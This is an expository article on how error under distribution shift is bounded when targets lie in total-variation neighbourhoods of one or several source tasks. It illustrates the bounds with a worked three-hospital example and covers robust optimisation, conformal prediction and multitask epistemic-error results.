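# Total-variation neighbourhoods as a model of distribution shift: how error grows with neighbourhood size and the spread of source tasks

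## What does it mean for a new task to lie near the old ones?

Distribution shift occurs when people use a machine-learning model on data that differ systematically from its training data. For example, a model that predicts patient outcomes may be trained on records from three hospitals and used at a fourth, which admits different patients and treats them differently. Nobody can guarantee anything about the model's accuracy there without assuming some limit on how much the fourth hospital differs from the others. A total-variation neighbourhood is one such limit. It contains every probability distribution within a chosen distance ε of a known one, where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The idea goes back to the robust statistics of the 1960s, which dealt with small departures from one known distribution. With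 several training sources there are several known distributions, and the error on new data depends on how much the sources differ from one another as well as on ε.

### Tasks, predictors and epistemic error

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (Sloman, Caprio and Kaski, 2026), which derives an error bound for learners with several sources. In the paper's motivating medical example, a modeller has plenty of records from somewhat dissimilar locations and few from the location of interest, and has to decide which to train on.

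A task is a probability distribution that generates data, such as the distribution of patient outcomes at one hospital. The learner trains on data from source tasks and makes predictions on a target task. Sloman and colleagues treat the tasks themselves as random. Each source task is drawn independently from a task distribution, which is a probability distribution over tasks, and the target task is drawn from its own task distribution, which may or may not be the same. Generating a data point therefore takes two random draws, first of a hospital and then of a patient there. Averaging over the hospitals gives a single distribution over patients, called the barycentre. It assigns each event the average of its probabilities under the individual tasks, and it is also the distribution of the pooled data.

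As a running example, suppose three hospitals are equally likely as sources and every patient has one of three outcomes: a short stay, a long stay or a transfer elsewhere. The example leaves out everything a doctor might know about the individual patient.

| Distribution | Short stay | Long stay | Transfer | Distance from hospital 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
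| Hospital 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Barycentre | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/15 |
| A possible target | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column uses total-variation distance, whose calculation follows shortly.

The learner outputs a predictor, which gives a probability for every outcome rather than a single best guess. The difference matters because a learner can be wrong in two senses. A learner that knows hospital 1's distribution exactly will guess a short stay for any one patient, and that guess is wrong for 40% of patients. More records from hospital 1 would not help, because the outcomes themselves vary. This irreducible uncertainty is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the distribution itself, which a learner can reduce by acquiring knowledge. For example, a learner that has only pooled the three hospitals' records predicts one third for each outcome, and better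 information would correct its error at hospital 1.

Ordinary measures of prediction loss combine reducible and irreducible error. A high loss may mean that the learner has the wrong distribution, or only that the hospital is hard to predict. Sloman and colleagues isolate the reducible part by defining epistemic error as the total-variation distance between the predictor and the target task. At hospital 1, the learner that knows the distribution has an epistemic error of zero, even though it guesses wrong 40% of the time. The pooling learner has an epistemic error of 4/15, or about 0.27.

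### Four readings of total-variation distance

Take two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, and let an event be any set of outcomes. The total-variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Total-variation distance runs from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. (With infinitely many events, a supremum replaces the maximum.) In the table, the possible target has 0.1 more probability on a short stay than hospital 1, 0.1 less on a transfer and the same on a long stay. No combination of outcomes gives a larger gap, so the distance is 0.1.

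Checking every event soon becomes tedious, and a second formula avoids it:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over outcomes and p(x) and q(x) are the two probabilities of outcome x. For hospitals 1 and 2 the differences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.8, and half of that is 0.4. By symmetry every pair of hospitals lies 0.4 apart. From the barycentre to hospital 1 the differences are 4/15, 2/15 and 2/15, and half their sum is 4/15; hospitals 2 and 3 give the same figure.

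The two formulas agree because both equal P's total surplus over Q on the set of outcomes where P gives at least as much probability as Q. Since both distributions sum to one, P has an equal deficit on the remaining outcomes. The sum of absolute differences counts both the surplus and the deficit, so the formula halves it. The surplus is also the largest gap between P and Q on any event, since adding an outcome to the set where Q has more probability, or removing one where P has more, shrinks the gap.

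The third reading involves drawing from both distributions at once. A coupling is a procedure that produces a pair of outcomes, one distributed according to P and the other according to Q, which may depend on each other in any way. The total-variation distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two outcomes differ. Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, prove this by constructing the best coupling. No coupling can make both draws land on a given outcome more often than the smaller of its two probabilities, and the best coupling reaches this limit for every outcome. For hospital 1 and the target, the smaller values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 0.9. The best coupling therefore gives both patients the same outcome with probability 0.9, and in the remaining 0.1 of cases the hospital 1 patient has a transfer and the target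 patient a short stay.

This means ε is roughly the fraction of records that must be altered to make a sample from one distribution look like a sample from the other. For example, if about a hundred transfers among a thousand patients from hospital 1 are changed into short stays, the result can pass for a thousand patients from the target. *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, shows that if P and Q are ε apart, then n independent records from P are n records from Q with a fraction only slightly above ε altered, with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

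Finally, total-variation distance measures how well anyone can tell two distributions apart from a single draw. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a record comes from hospital 1 or from the target, and an observer who sees only the outcome has to name the source. The observer does best by naming the distribution that gives the outcome the higher probability, which is the target after a short stay and hospital 1 after a transfer. After a long stay, either answer does equally well. This rule is right with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55. In general, the best accuracy when the two sources are equally likely is (1 + TV)/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018), a paper on testing for conditional independence, includes a lemma that gives the equivalent lowest error rate, ½ − ½TV. For hospitals 1 and 2, the best rule would be right 70% of the time.

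A distance of 0.1 is therefore hard to notice in one patient. It is also the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time, and between two normal distributions with equal standard deviations whose means are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives a lower bound on the number of tosses needed to identify each of two such coins with 90% reliability. For the fair coin and the 60% coin, the bound is 32 tosses. More may be needed, but a difference that is hard to notice in one record may be clear in a few hundred. Anyone with that many records from the target hospital could check the closeness directly, so the neighbourhood assumption matters most to people who have no such records.

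Papers differ on whether the definition of total-variation distance includes a factor of one half. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) defines its total-variation set by Σ |p(x) − q(x)| ≤ ε, without the half, so ε can be as large as 2. For small ε, the worst distribution in the set moves only ε/2 of probability from the outcome with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. *An introduction to Coupling* (2025) also omits the half, which makes its distance twice the largest gap over events. On that scale, the target in the table is 0.2 from hospital 1. Using one paper's ε in another's formula without checking the definitions can introduce an error of a factor of two, or four if the formula squares ε.

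### The neighbourhood assumption

Sloman and colleagues assume that, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1, every possible target task lies within total-variation distance ε of at least one possible source task. They call ε the size of the neighbourhood. Different targets may have different nearest sources, and the learner isn't told which source is near a given target.

In the example, the target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) satisfies the assumption with ε = 0.1 because it lies 0.1 from hospital 1. Its distance of 0.5 from hospitals 2 and 3 does not matter. The target is also an unseen task, meaning one that could not have been drawn as a source, because the source task distribution contains only the three hospitals.

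A hospital where one third of patients have each outcome matches the pooled data exactly, but it lies 4/15 from each of the three sources, so the assumption excludes it at ε = 0.1. At this size, the neighbourhoods surround the individual hospitals and do not fill the space between them. From ε = 0.4 upwards, the assumption permits every distribution over three outcomes. This is because the distributions furthest from all three hospitals are those in which every patient has the same outcome, and each of these lies 0.4 from its nearest source. Whether a given ε is small therefore depends on where the sources lie. The bounds use two measures of the sources' spread, the diameter (the largest distance between two sources, here 0.4) and the radius (the largest distance from the barycentre to a source, here 4/15).

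An appendix to the same paper also uses ε for a different assumption, that the source and target task distributions are within total-variation distance ε of each other. The events are now sets of hospitals instead of sets of patient outcomes, and the consequences are very different.

Suppose that with probability 0.9 the target is one of the three familiar hospitals, each equally likely, and with probability 0.1 it is a specialist unit that transfers every patient. The two task distributions are only 0.1 apart, but the specialist unit is 0.4 from hospital 3, its nearest source, and no hospital in this example could be farther from its nearest source. If instead the target is always (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the neighbourhood assumption holds with ε = 0.1, but the two task distributions have no hospital in common, so they are at distance 1. Even if the target is always hospital 1, which is already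 one of the sources, the task distributions are 2/3 apart.

Closeness of the task distributions limits how often a strange hospital can appear, but that hospital can be arbitrarily strange. The neighbourhood assumption instead limits how strange a new hospital can be, without restricting how often each kind appears. An ε chosen under one assumption therefore has no meaning under the other. The neighbourhood assumption suits someone who expects a new hospital to resemble one of the old ones but doesn't know which. Closeness of the task distributions suits a network that mostly serves familiar hospitals and occasionally admits an odd one.

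### Contamination and the history of the idea

The oldest version of the neighbourhood is narrower than the total-variation one. In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber modelled bad data by a mixture,

Q = (1 − ε)P + εN,

in which P is the distribution one believes in and N is an arbitrary contaminating distribution. A share 1 − ε of the records really comes from P, and the rest could come from anywhere: a faulty form, say, or another clinic's patients. The difference between P and Q is ε times the difference between P and N, so TV(P, Q) = ε × TV(P, N), which is at most ε. Every contaminated distribution therefore lies in the total-variation neighbourhood of the same size.

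The reverse is false, because contamination can add records but cannot remove any. The University of Washington notes describe general corruption as removing some good points and then adding bad ones, whereas Huber's model allows only the adding. In the example, contaminating hospital 1 with ε = 0.1 keeps at least nine tenths of each original probability, so the share of transfers cannot fall below 0.18, but the target's share is 0.1. Reaching (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) by contamination requires ε = 0.5, with half of all records coming from the distribution (0.8, 0.2, 0), although the total-variation distance is only 0.1. An analyst who expects a new hospital to have fewer cases of some kind, and not just extra ones, needs the total-variation neighbourhood.

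Huber soon applied neighbourhoods to hypothesis testing. The classical test between two distributions takes the ratio of the probabilities they give to each observation and multiplies these ratios together. A single observation with an extreme ratio can then decide the outcome, and it may be a recording error. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, assumed that the true distribution lies in a neighbourhood of one of the two idealised models. He showed that, for both contamination and total-variation neighbourhoods, the test with the best worst-case performance censors the ratios, which stops any one observation from counting too much. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the later history, including Donoho and Liu's use of total variation in 1988 to define departures from a true distribution.

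In parallel work on beliefs, researchers in imprecise probability represent uncertainty about a distribution by a credal set. This is a set of distributions, any of which might be the true one, and it is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any member gives it. Around hospital 1 with ε = 0.1, the probability of a transfer can range from 0.1 to 0.3 in the total-variation neighbourhood and from 0.18 to 0.28 in the contamination set. *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (Wasserman and Kadane, 1990) considers Bayesian inference when the prior, the distribution that expresses belief before seeing data, is known only to lie in some set. It gives an upper bound on the probability of an event after the data arrive. Under mild conditions on the set, the bound is exact if and only if the upper probabilities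 are 2-alternating, meaning that for any two events the upper probabilities of their union and intersection add up to no more than those of the events themselves. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to cases where the likelihood, the link between hypothesis and data, is also uncertain. Michele Caprio is also a co-author of the 2026 bound.

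Sloman and colleagues cite Wasserman and Kadane as a precedent for total-variation neighbourhoods. The earlier work used neighbourhoods centred on a single prior, which represents a belief about hypotheses. Sloman and colleagues instead use neighbourhoods around the data distributions of several source tasks. The total-variation neighbourhood of one hospital is convex and so forms a credal set, but the combined neighbourhoods of three hospitals generally do not form one. The average hospital, for example, is excluded even though it is a mixture of three permitted distributions.

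Optimisation researchers have kept to neighbourhoods around a single distribution. In distributionally robust optimisation, a decision-maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a given set. Kuhn and colleagues date the use of neighbourhoods around a reference distribution, usually the observed data, to papers from 2013 and 2016. How much a shift can raise the expected loss then depends on ε and the range of possible losses, since a single centre has no spread of sources.

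## With one source task, how much can a shift of known size cost?

Take a model that has finished training at one hospital, whose patients follow a distribution P, and suppose that a second hospital adopts it. The second hospital's patients follow Q, which lies within total-variation distance ε of P. A record here includes everything that affects the loss, such as the patient's symptoms as well as the outcome, and the loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output was for that patient. The average loss under P is the source risk, and the average under Q is the target risk. If every loss lies between 0 and M, then

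target risk ≤ source risk + Mε.

A short proof uses the coupling interpretation of total-variation distance. If we draw one patient from each hospital using the best coupling, the two records differ with probability at most ε. The losses can differ only when the records do, and then the target loss exceeds the source loss by at most M. So the target loss is higher by at most Mε on average.

This argument holds however the model works and whatever makes the hospitals differ, provided the model stays fixed and the source risk comes from patients it did not train on. If the source risk is estimated from a finite sample, its sampling error adds to Mε.

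### The exact worst case

The worst distribution in the neighbourhood comes from moving the share ε of probability with the smallest losses to the largest possible loss. Each unit of probability moved raises the mean loss by its new loss minus its old loss, so no other shift of size ε raises the mean more. The table shows a case with three possible losses.

| Loss | Source probability | Worst case, ε = 0.05 | Worst case, ε = 0.95 |
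|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Mean loss | 0.19 | 0.69 | 9.64 |

At ε = 0.05 the mean loss rises from 0.19 to 0.69, entirely because the probability of the worst outcome rises from 1% to 6%. The basic bound gives the same figure, 0.19 + 10 × 0.05, because all the probability that moved came from patients with no loss. At ε = 0.95 there are too few such patients, so the exact worst case is 9.64, slightly below the bound's 9.69. The bound is also too high when even the best outcome has a positive loss. If losses range from m to M, the difference M − m can replace M in the bound.

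Gotoh and colleagues define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case mean rises as ε increases from zero. For total variation, it depends only on the difference between the largest and smallest losses. For neighbourhoods based on smooth divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst-case mean rises with the square root of the neighbourhood size, at a rate given by the standard deviation of the loss. In the table, the standard deviation is about 1.03. If the loss of 10 became a hundred times rarer, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.3, but each unit of total-variation distance would still add 10 to the worst-case mean. Making a large loss rarer at the source therefore improves a total-variation guarantee only by reducing that loss's small contribution to the source risk.

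This can change which decision is best. Suppose an alternative policy has a loss of 0.4 for every patient. It is worse than the policy in the table if the target matches the source, but no shift can change its mean loss. Once ε exceeds 0.021, it has the lower worst-case mean loss.

The exact worst case also has a formula in terms of conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, define the α-CVaR as the average loss over the worst share α of cases. Removing the share ε with the smallest losses leaves the worst 1 − ε, so

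worst-case mean = (1 − ε) × CVaR over the worst 1 − ε + ε × largest loss.

In the table with ε = 0.05, the average over the worst 95% is 0.19/0.95 = 0.2, and 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 is again 0.69. (Writers on finance often label CVaR by the share they discard, so the same quantity may appear with 0.05 instead of 0.95.)

CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, which generally weight bad outcomes more heavily than an ordinary average does. Rahimian, Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello (2021), in *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study decisions made in stages as information arrives, where guarding against a total-variation neighbourhood at every stage is equivalent to minimising a nested series of coherent risk measures. The worst distribution is also easy to calculate when there are finitely many outcomes. Farokhi (2023), in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization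 with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance*, points out that it solves a linear program, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence would lead to a nonlinear one.

### Outcomes the source never produces

The largest possible loss depends on whether the target may include outcomes that never occur at the source. Suppose a certain drug reaction would have a loss of 100 but cannot happen at the source hospital, which does not stock the drug. At ε = 0.05, the full total-variation neighbourhood includes distributions in which 5% of patients have the reaction, so the worst-case mean loss is 0.19 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.19. Many authors in machine learning, including Zhai and colleagues, require any outcome with probability zero at the source to have probability zero at the target too. Under that condition the largest available loss is 10, and the worst case stays at 0.69.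 The restricted neighbourhood suits a shift that only changes the mix of patient types already seen at the source, but its worst case does not account for new types.

The choice matters even more when losses have no upper limit, as with the cost of treatment. If the neighbourhood allows new outcomes, the worst-case mean is infinite for every ε above zero, because a little probability can move to an arbitrarily large cost. Restricting the neighbourhood to outcomes possible at the source helps only if source costs have an upper limit. If they follow an exponential distribution, for example, arbitrarily large costs are possible and the worst case is again infinite.

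An analyst may miss this because the reference distribution is often a finite list of records. The restricted worst case then moves probability to the most expensive patient on the list, so it is finite. But it depends on which patients happened to be sampled, and it will tend to grow as more records are added. A guarantee for unbounded losses needs something extra, such as a cap on the loss, a limit on the tails, or a distance that accounts for how far probability moves.

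### Error rates, and why robust training may change nothing

For a classifier, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. The worst distribution turns a share ε of correct cases into errors:

worst-case error = min(1, error + ε).

A measured failure rate of 0.1% with ε = 1% therefore guarantees only 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. Cutting the measured rate to 0.01% would improve the guarantee only to 1.01%. To guarantee a failure rate of 0.2%, the user of the 0.1% model would have to know that ε is no more than 0.1%. For rare failures, nearly all of the guarantee comes from the assumption about the target, and further testing at the source adds little. (A classifier that makes no errors at all is a special case. In the restricted neighbourhood its worst-case error remains zero, because there are no misclassified cases to make more common.)

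Choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case error gives the same result as ordinary training, because the formula adds ε to every classifier's error rate and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The exception is when the worst-case error reaches 1, where classifiers tie. The ranking of the two policies above could change because their losses had different ranges, but imperfect classifiers all have losses that range from 0 to 1.

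Hu, Niu and colleagues proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) for a broad class of neighbourhoods based on f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average over the source of a convex function f(r), where r is the ratio of an outcome's target probability to its source probability. Total-variation distance is the case f(r) = ½|r − 1|, restricted to targets whose possible outcomes are all possible at the source. By their first theorem, a classifier whose worst-case error is below 1 has a lower worst-case error than another classifier exactly when its ordinary error is lower.

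Designers rarely train a classifier on its error rate, which is hard to optimise. They train on a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, and then evaluate the classifier by its error rate. Hu and colleagues showed that robust training on a standard substitute still leads to the best classifier for the source distribution, if that distribution is known exactly and the classifier can take any form. This theorem requires a differentiable f, so it does not cover total variation, whose f has a kink at r = 1. They also considered finite data and restricted models with a single numerical output, such as binary classifiers. In that setting, any point where robust training settles is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without necessarily making its error rate more robust.

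They traced the problem partly to how loosely the neighbourhood is constrained, which lets the worst distribution give extra weight to exactly the patients the classifier gets wrong. They proposed having the user sort the data into groups and assuming that only the groups' proportions change. Patients within a group then gain or lose weight together, and a classifier can become more robust by performing more evenly across groups.

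The experiments compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear models and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with class labels as the groups. On the "adult" dataset, ordinary training had an error of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in class proportions. Unstructured robust training did no better, at 15.4% and 30.4%. Training with the group assumption gave 18.7% and 19.1%, so its error was more stable but higher when nothing shifted. Its worst-case error was lower than that of ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets and the same on the other. The evaluation used the same kind of shift that the method assumed, so it did not test what happens if the user picks the wrong groups.

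Other researchers accepted the theorem but disputed how much it rules out. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses robust training to protect minority groups without records of who belongs to them. It concedes that the robust bound can be loose for error rates, because the worst distribution may contain only misclassified examples. But the bound still holds for the group with the highest risk, and in some of the paper's examples it is nearly tight.

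Zhai and colleagues gave a simpler proof for CVaR, using the fact that the CVaR of a classifier's errors is its error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. They then avoided the result by choosing a classifier at random for each patient. A single classifier with 90% accuracy is wrong about all of its worst 10% of patients. If five classifiers are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right about any given patient, picking one at random still gives 90% accuracy overall, but no patient has more than a 20% chance of an error. The average error over the worst 10% of patients is therefore 20%.

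The same trick works for total variation if the neighbourhood excludes new outcomes. Moving a share ε of patients from those with no chance of an error to those with a 20% chance adds only 0.2ε to the error rate. At ε = 0.1, the worst-case error rate is 12%, compared with 20% for the single classifier. The advantage disappears if the target may include new patients whom all five classifiers get wrong.

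Even when ordinary training finds the right classifier, certifying it may take more data. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study a family of neighbourhoods that includes the chi-squared divergence but not total variation. Under the chi-squared divergence, the worst distribution can raise a very small error to something proportional to its square root. When a perfect classifier exists, the number of examples needed to bring the worst-case error down to a level a therefore grows as 1/a², compared with 1/a in ordinary learning. By contrast, the full total-variation neighbourhood adds a constant ε to the error, so if the measured source error is off by one percentage point, the worst-case estimate is off by at most one point.

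### When the labels change as well

So far ε has covered every difference between the two hospitals at once. An older bound separates a change in the patients from a change in what the labels mean. Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2006 and 2010, and Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, derive it for classifiers with two labels. They assume that each hospital has a fixed rule that assigns a label to every patient description, and the rules may differ. The bound is

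target error ≤ source error + TV(source inputs, target inputs) + probability that the two rules disagree on a source patient.

The proof first keeps the source patients but relabels them by the target's rule. The classifier's error can rise only on patients whose label changed, which gives the last term. The proof then replaces the source patients with the target's. Because the labelling rule is now fixed, whether the classifier is wrong depends only on the patient's description, so the probability of error can rise by at most the total-variation distance between the source and target input distributions.

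For example, suppose a classifier predicts long stays with an error of 5%, the patient descriptions at the two hospitals are 0.1 apart, and the target uses a different cut-off for "long" that would relabel 3% of source patients. The target error is then at most 5% + 10% + 3% = 18%. The same two steps show that the complete records, with descriptions and labels together, are at most 0.13 apart, so the basic bound with ε = 0.13 also gives 18%. Separating the terms still helps, because a hospital can compare patient descriptions without target labels. It can't estimate the label term from unlabelled records, though, so a classifier can fail badly even when the patient descriptions at the two hospitals match exactly.

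Feng and Tian compare the learner's target error with that of the best classifier the same method could have found for the target. They show that the gap is at most twice the input distance plus twice the label term, plus a term for the finite sample. The shift counts twice because the target's best classifier may perform poorly on the source, and the chosen classifier may get worse on the target. In the example, the two shift terms allow a gap of 26 percentage points. Feng and Tian also note that neither term depends on which classifiers the learner can choose from, so the bound may be looser than necessary.

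### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and the user chooses the probability 1 − α with which the set should contain the true label. The method computes a score for each record in a calibration sample, where a higher score means the label fits the patient worse. It then finds a threshold that about 1 − α of these scores do not exceed. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee, known as coverage, holds when the new record comes from the same distribution as the calibration records.

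If the new record instead comes from a distribution within total-variation distance ε of the source, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε. This is because, once the calibration records have fixed the threshold, missing the true label is an event whose probability can rise by at most ε. When ε = 0.05, a method calibrated for 90% coverage has at least 85%, and a user who needs 90% at the target can calibrate for 95%. When ε = 0.1, this no longer works, because the user would need 100% coverage at the source, which in general only a set of all the labels can guarantee.

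Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023) consider a more general case where each calibration record may come from a different distribution. They bound the lost coverage by a weighted sum of total-variation distances, so the user can give more weight to records that are likely to resemble the new one.

Later work has mostly tried to replace the total-variation distance, which is hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) repeats the total-variation bound but calls estimating the distance impractical without knowing the two probability densities, and offers alternatives that work with unlabelled target data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives upper bounds on the coverage gap for scores that cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the patient description changes. Its summary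 measure averages the gap over all values of α, so the gap could be large at the level someone uses even when the average is small.

*C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language-model training, tests the total-variation bound. It calibrated a model on school mathematics problems, aiming for 88% coverage. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on much harder science questions. This result is consistent with the bound, but it does not show that a tighter bound would be safe to assume, because most real shifts should do less harm than the worst shift of the same size.

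### From epistemic error to log loss

The guarantees so far concern losses and error rates. A learner that outputs probabilities also has an epistemic error e, the distance from its predictor to the target. With one source, e is at most ε plus the distance from the predictor to the source, so it is at most ε if the predictor matches the source exactly.

Many people judge such predictors by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Sloman and colleagues show that when there are finitely many outcomes and v is the smallest probability the predictor gives to any of them,

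average log loss on the target ≤ 2e²/v + entropy of the target.

The entropy is the log loss of a predictor that matches the target exactly, so it measures the aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the log loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the predictor. Sloman and colleagues bound this divergence with a known reverse Pinsker inequality, but a short direct argument also works. Because ln x is never more than x − 1, the divergence is at most Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x), where q is the target and p the predictor. Every p(x) is at least v, no difference |q(x) − p(x)| exceeds e, and these differences add up to 2e, so the divergence is at most 2e²/v.

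Suppose the learner predicts hospital 1's distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the target is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Then the epistemic error e is 0.1 and v is 0.2, so the bound allows an excess of 0.1 over the target's entropy of 0.80. The actual excess is about 0.04. Because the bound depends on the square of e, halving a small e cuts the allowed excess to a quarter.

Because it divides by v, the squared bound becomes very loose when the predictor considers some outcome very unlikely. With e = 0.1 and v = 0.001, it allows an excess of 20, although the log loss on a single patient can never exceed ln 1000, or about 6.9. The basic bound from the start of this section is tighter here. If the predictor were exactly right, its average log loss would be its own entropy. The target is at distance e from the predictor, and every log loss lies between 0 and ln(1/v), so the average on the target is at most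 the predictor's entropy plus e × ln(1/v). For v = 0.001, the added term is only 0.69. For the hospital 1 predictor, however, the squared bound is tighter, at 0.90 compared with 1.11 for the basic bound. The basic bound is also more practical because the learner can compute the predictor's entropy, whereas the target's entropy is usually unknown. Neither bound helps if the predictor gives some outcome a probability of zero, since the log loss is infinite when that outcome occurs.

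## With several source tasks, how does their spread add to the error?

With one source task, a learner can match its predictor to that source, which keeps its epistemic error to at most ε. With three hospitals as sources, the target could resemble any of them. The learner has to use a single predictor for every possible target, so the predictor must lie some distance from most of the sources, and that distance adds to ε.

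### Adding up the distances

Total-variation distance obeys the triangle inequality. For any event and any third distribution R, the difference in probability between P and Q is at most the difference between P and R plus the difference between R and Q. Neither of those two differences can exceed the corresponding total-variation distance, so TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P, R) + TV(R, Q).

Sloman and colleagues use this to show that the learner's predictor is at most B + C from the source barycentre. The learner can only output predictors from its model class, and the approximation bias, B, is the distance from the best predictor in that class to the barycentre. The lack of convergence, C, is the distance from the learner's actual predictor to the best one, and is usually due to too little data or training.

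From the barycentre, the next step goes to the source nearest the target, which is at most the radius away. The last step, from that source to the target, is at most ε. Adding the steps gives

epistemic error ≤ B + C + radius + ε.

Suppose the learner's model cannot give a transfer a probability above 0.3. One of the closest distributions it can produce to the pooled data is then (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), so B is 1/30. Fitting the model to the records the learner receives gives (0.38, 0.32, 0.30), so C is 0.03. With a radius of 4/15 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.43. The actual worst case is 0.40, for the target (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) near hospital 3. The bound is slightly higher because it adds the lengths of steps that do not all lead directly away from the predictor.

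Once the learner is trained, this bound holds for every target that the neighbourhood assumption allows, even after an unlucky draw. Sloman and colleagues derive part of it on the way to a probabilistic bound, which allows exceptions. The radius has to cover every hospital that could have been a source, so an analyst who measures it only among the hospitals that supplied data may underestimate it.

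### Why the radius cannot exceed the diameter

The radius depends on how common each source is, since that determines the barycentre. The bound can use the diameter instead, which depends only on the distances between pairs of sources.

To see why, take any event and compare hospital 1's probability for it with the barycentre's. Since the barycentre averages over the source hospitals, the difference is the average of the differences between hospital 1 and each source hospital. None of these is larger than the diameter, so their average isn't either. The same argument works for every event and every hospital, which proves that the radius is at most the diameter. It relies on the convexity of total-variation distance: the distance to a mixture is at most the average distance to its parts. Hence

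epistemic error ≤ B + C + diameter + ε.

We can tighten the bound slightly because the average includes hospital 1 itself, which contributes a difference of zero. With m equally likely sources, the radius is therefore at most (1 − 1/m) times the diameter. For the three hospitals, this bound is ⅔ × 0.4 = 4/15, which equals their radius.

The diameter bound also covers a learner that copies one hospital, because every other source is within the diameter of that hospital. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A learner that copies hospital 1 has this error if the target is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), near hospital 2. Pooling the three hospitals reduces the worst case to 4/15 + 1/10 = 11/30, or about 0.37.

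### A limit on every learner

Better algorithms can reduce B and C, but they cannot remove the error due to spread. If two possible targets are at distance d from each other, a learner with no records from the target has to use the same predictor for both. By the triangle inequality, its errors on the two targets add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. Choosing a predictor at random does not help, because the two errors add up to at least d for every predictor, and so the expected errors do too.

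Moran and Nesterova (2025), in *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries*, apply the same fact to distances in general. They study a game in which one player tries to locate a hidden point by asking for its distance from other points, and receives inexact answers. Even after unlimited questions, several candidates may fit all the answers. The best guess is then the centre of the smallest ball that contains them, and the remaining error is that ball's radius, called the Chebyshev radius. If two candidates are at distance d, this radius is at least d/2, because no smaller ball can contain both. For a learner without target data, the candidates are all the targets that the neighbourhood assumption allows.

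Robust statistics has a similar argument. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), if a share ε of the data may come from an arbitrary source, nobody can tell apart two distributions within total-variation distance ε/(1 − ε). Some error then remains however much data there is, whereas the d/2 limit comes only from the lack of target records.

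The limit becomes stronger when the targets can lie beyond the sources. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two most distant source tasks, and let A be the event on which they differ most, with S₁ giving it the higher probability. Moving ε of S₁'s probability into A produces an allowed target, and so does moving ε of S₂'s probability out of A. The difference on A grows by 2ε, which puts the two targets at distance diameter + 2ε. Every predictor therefore has an error of at least

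diameter/2 + ε

on one of them. These moves are possible if S₁ has at least ε of probability outside A and S₂ has at least ε inside it. If either has less, it can move only what it has, and the limit is lower.

For hospitals 1 and 2, A can be a short stay. Moving 0.1 from transfers to short stays at hospital 1 gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and moving 0.1 from short to long stays at hospital 2 gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The two targets are 0.6 apart, so no learner can guarantee an error below 0.3.

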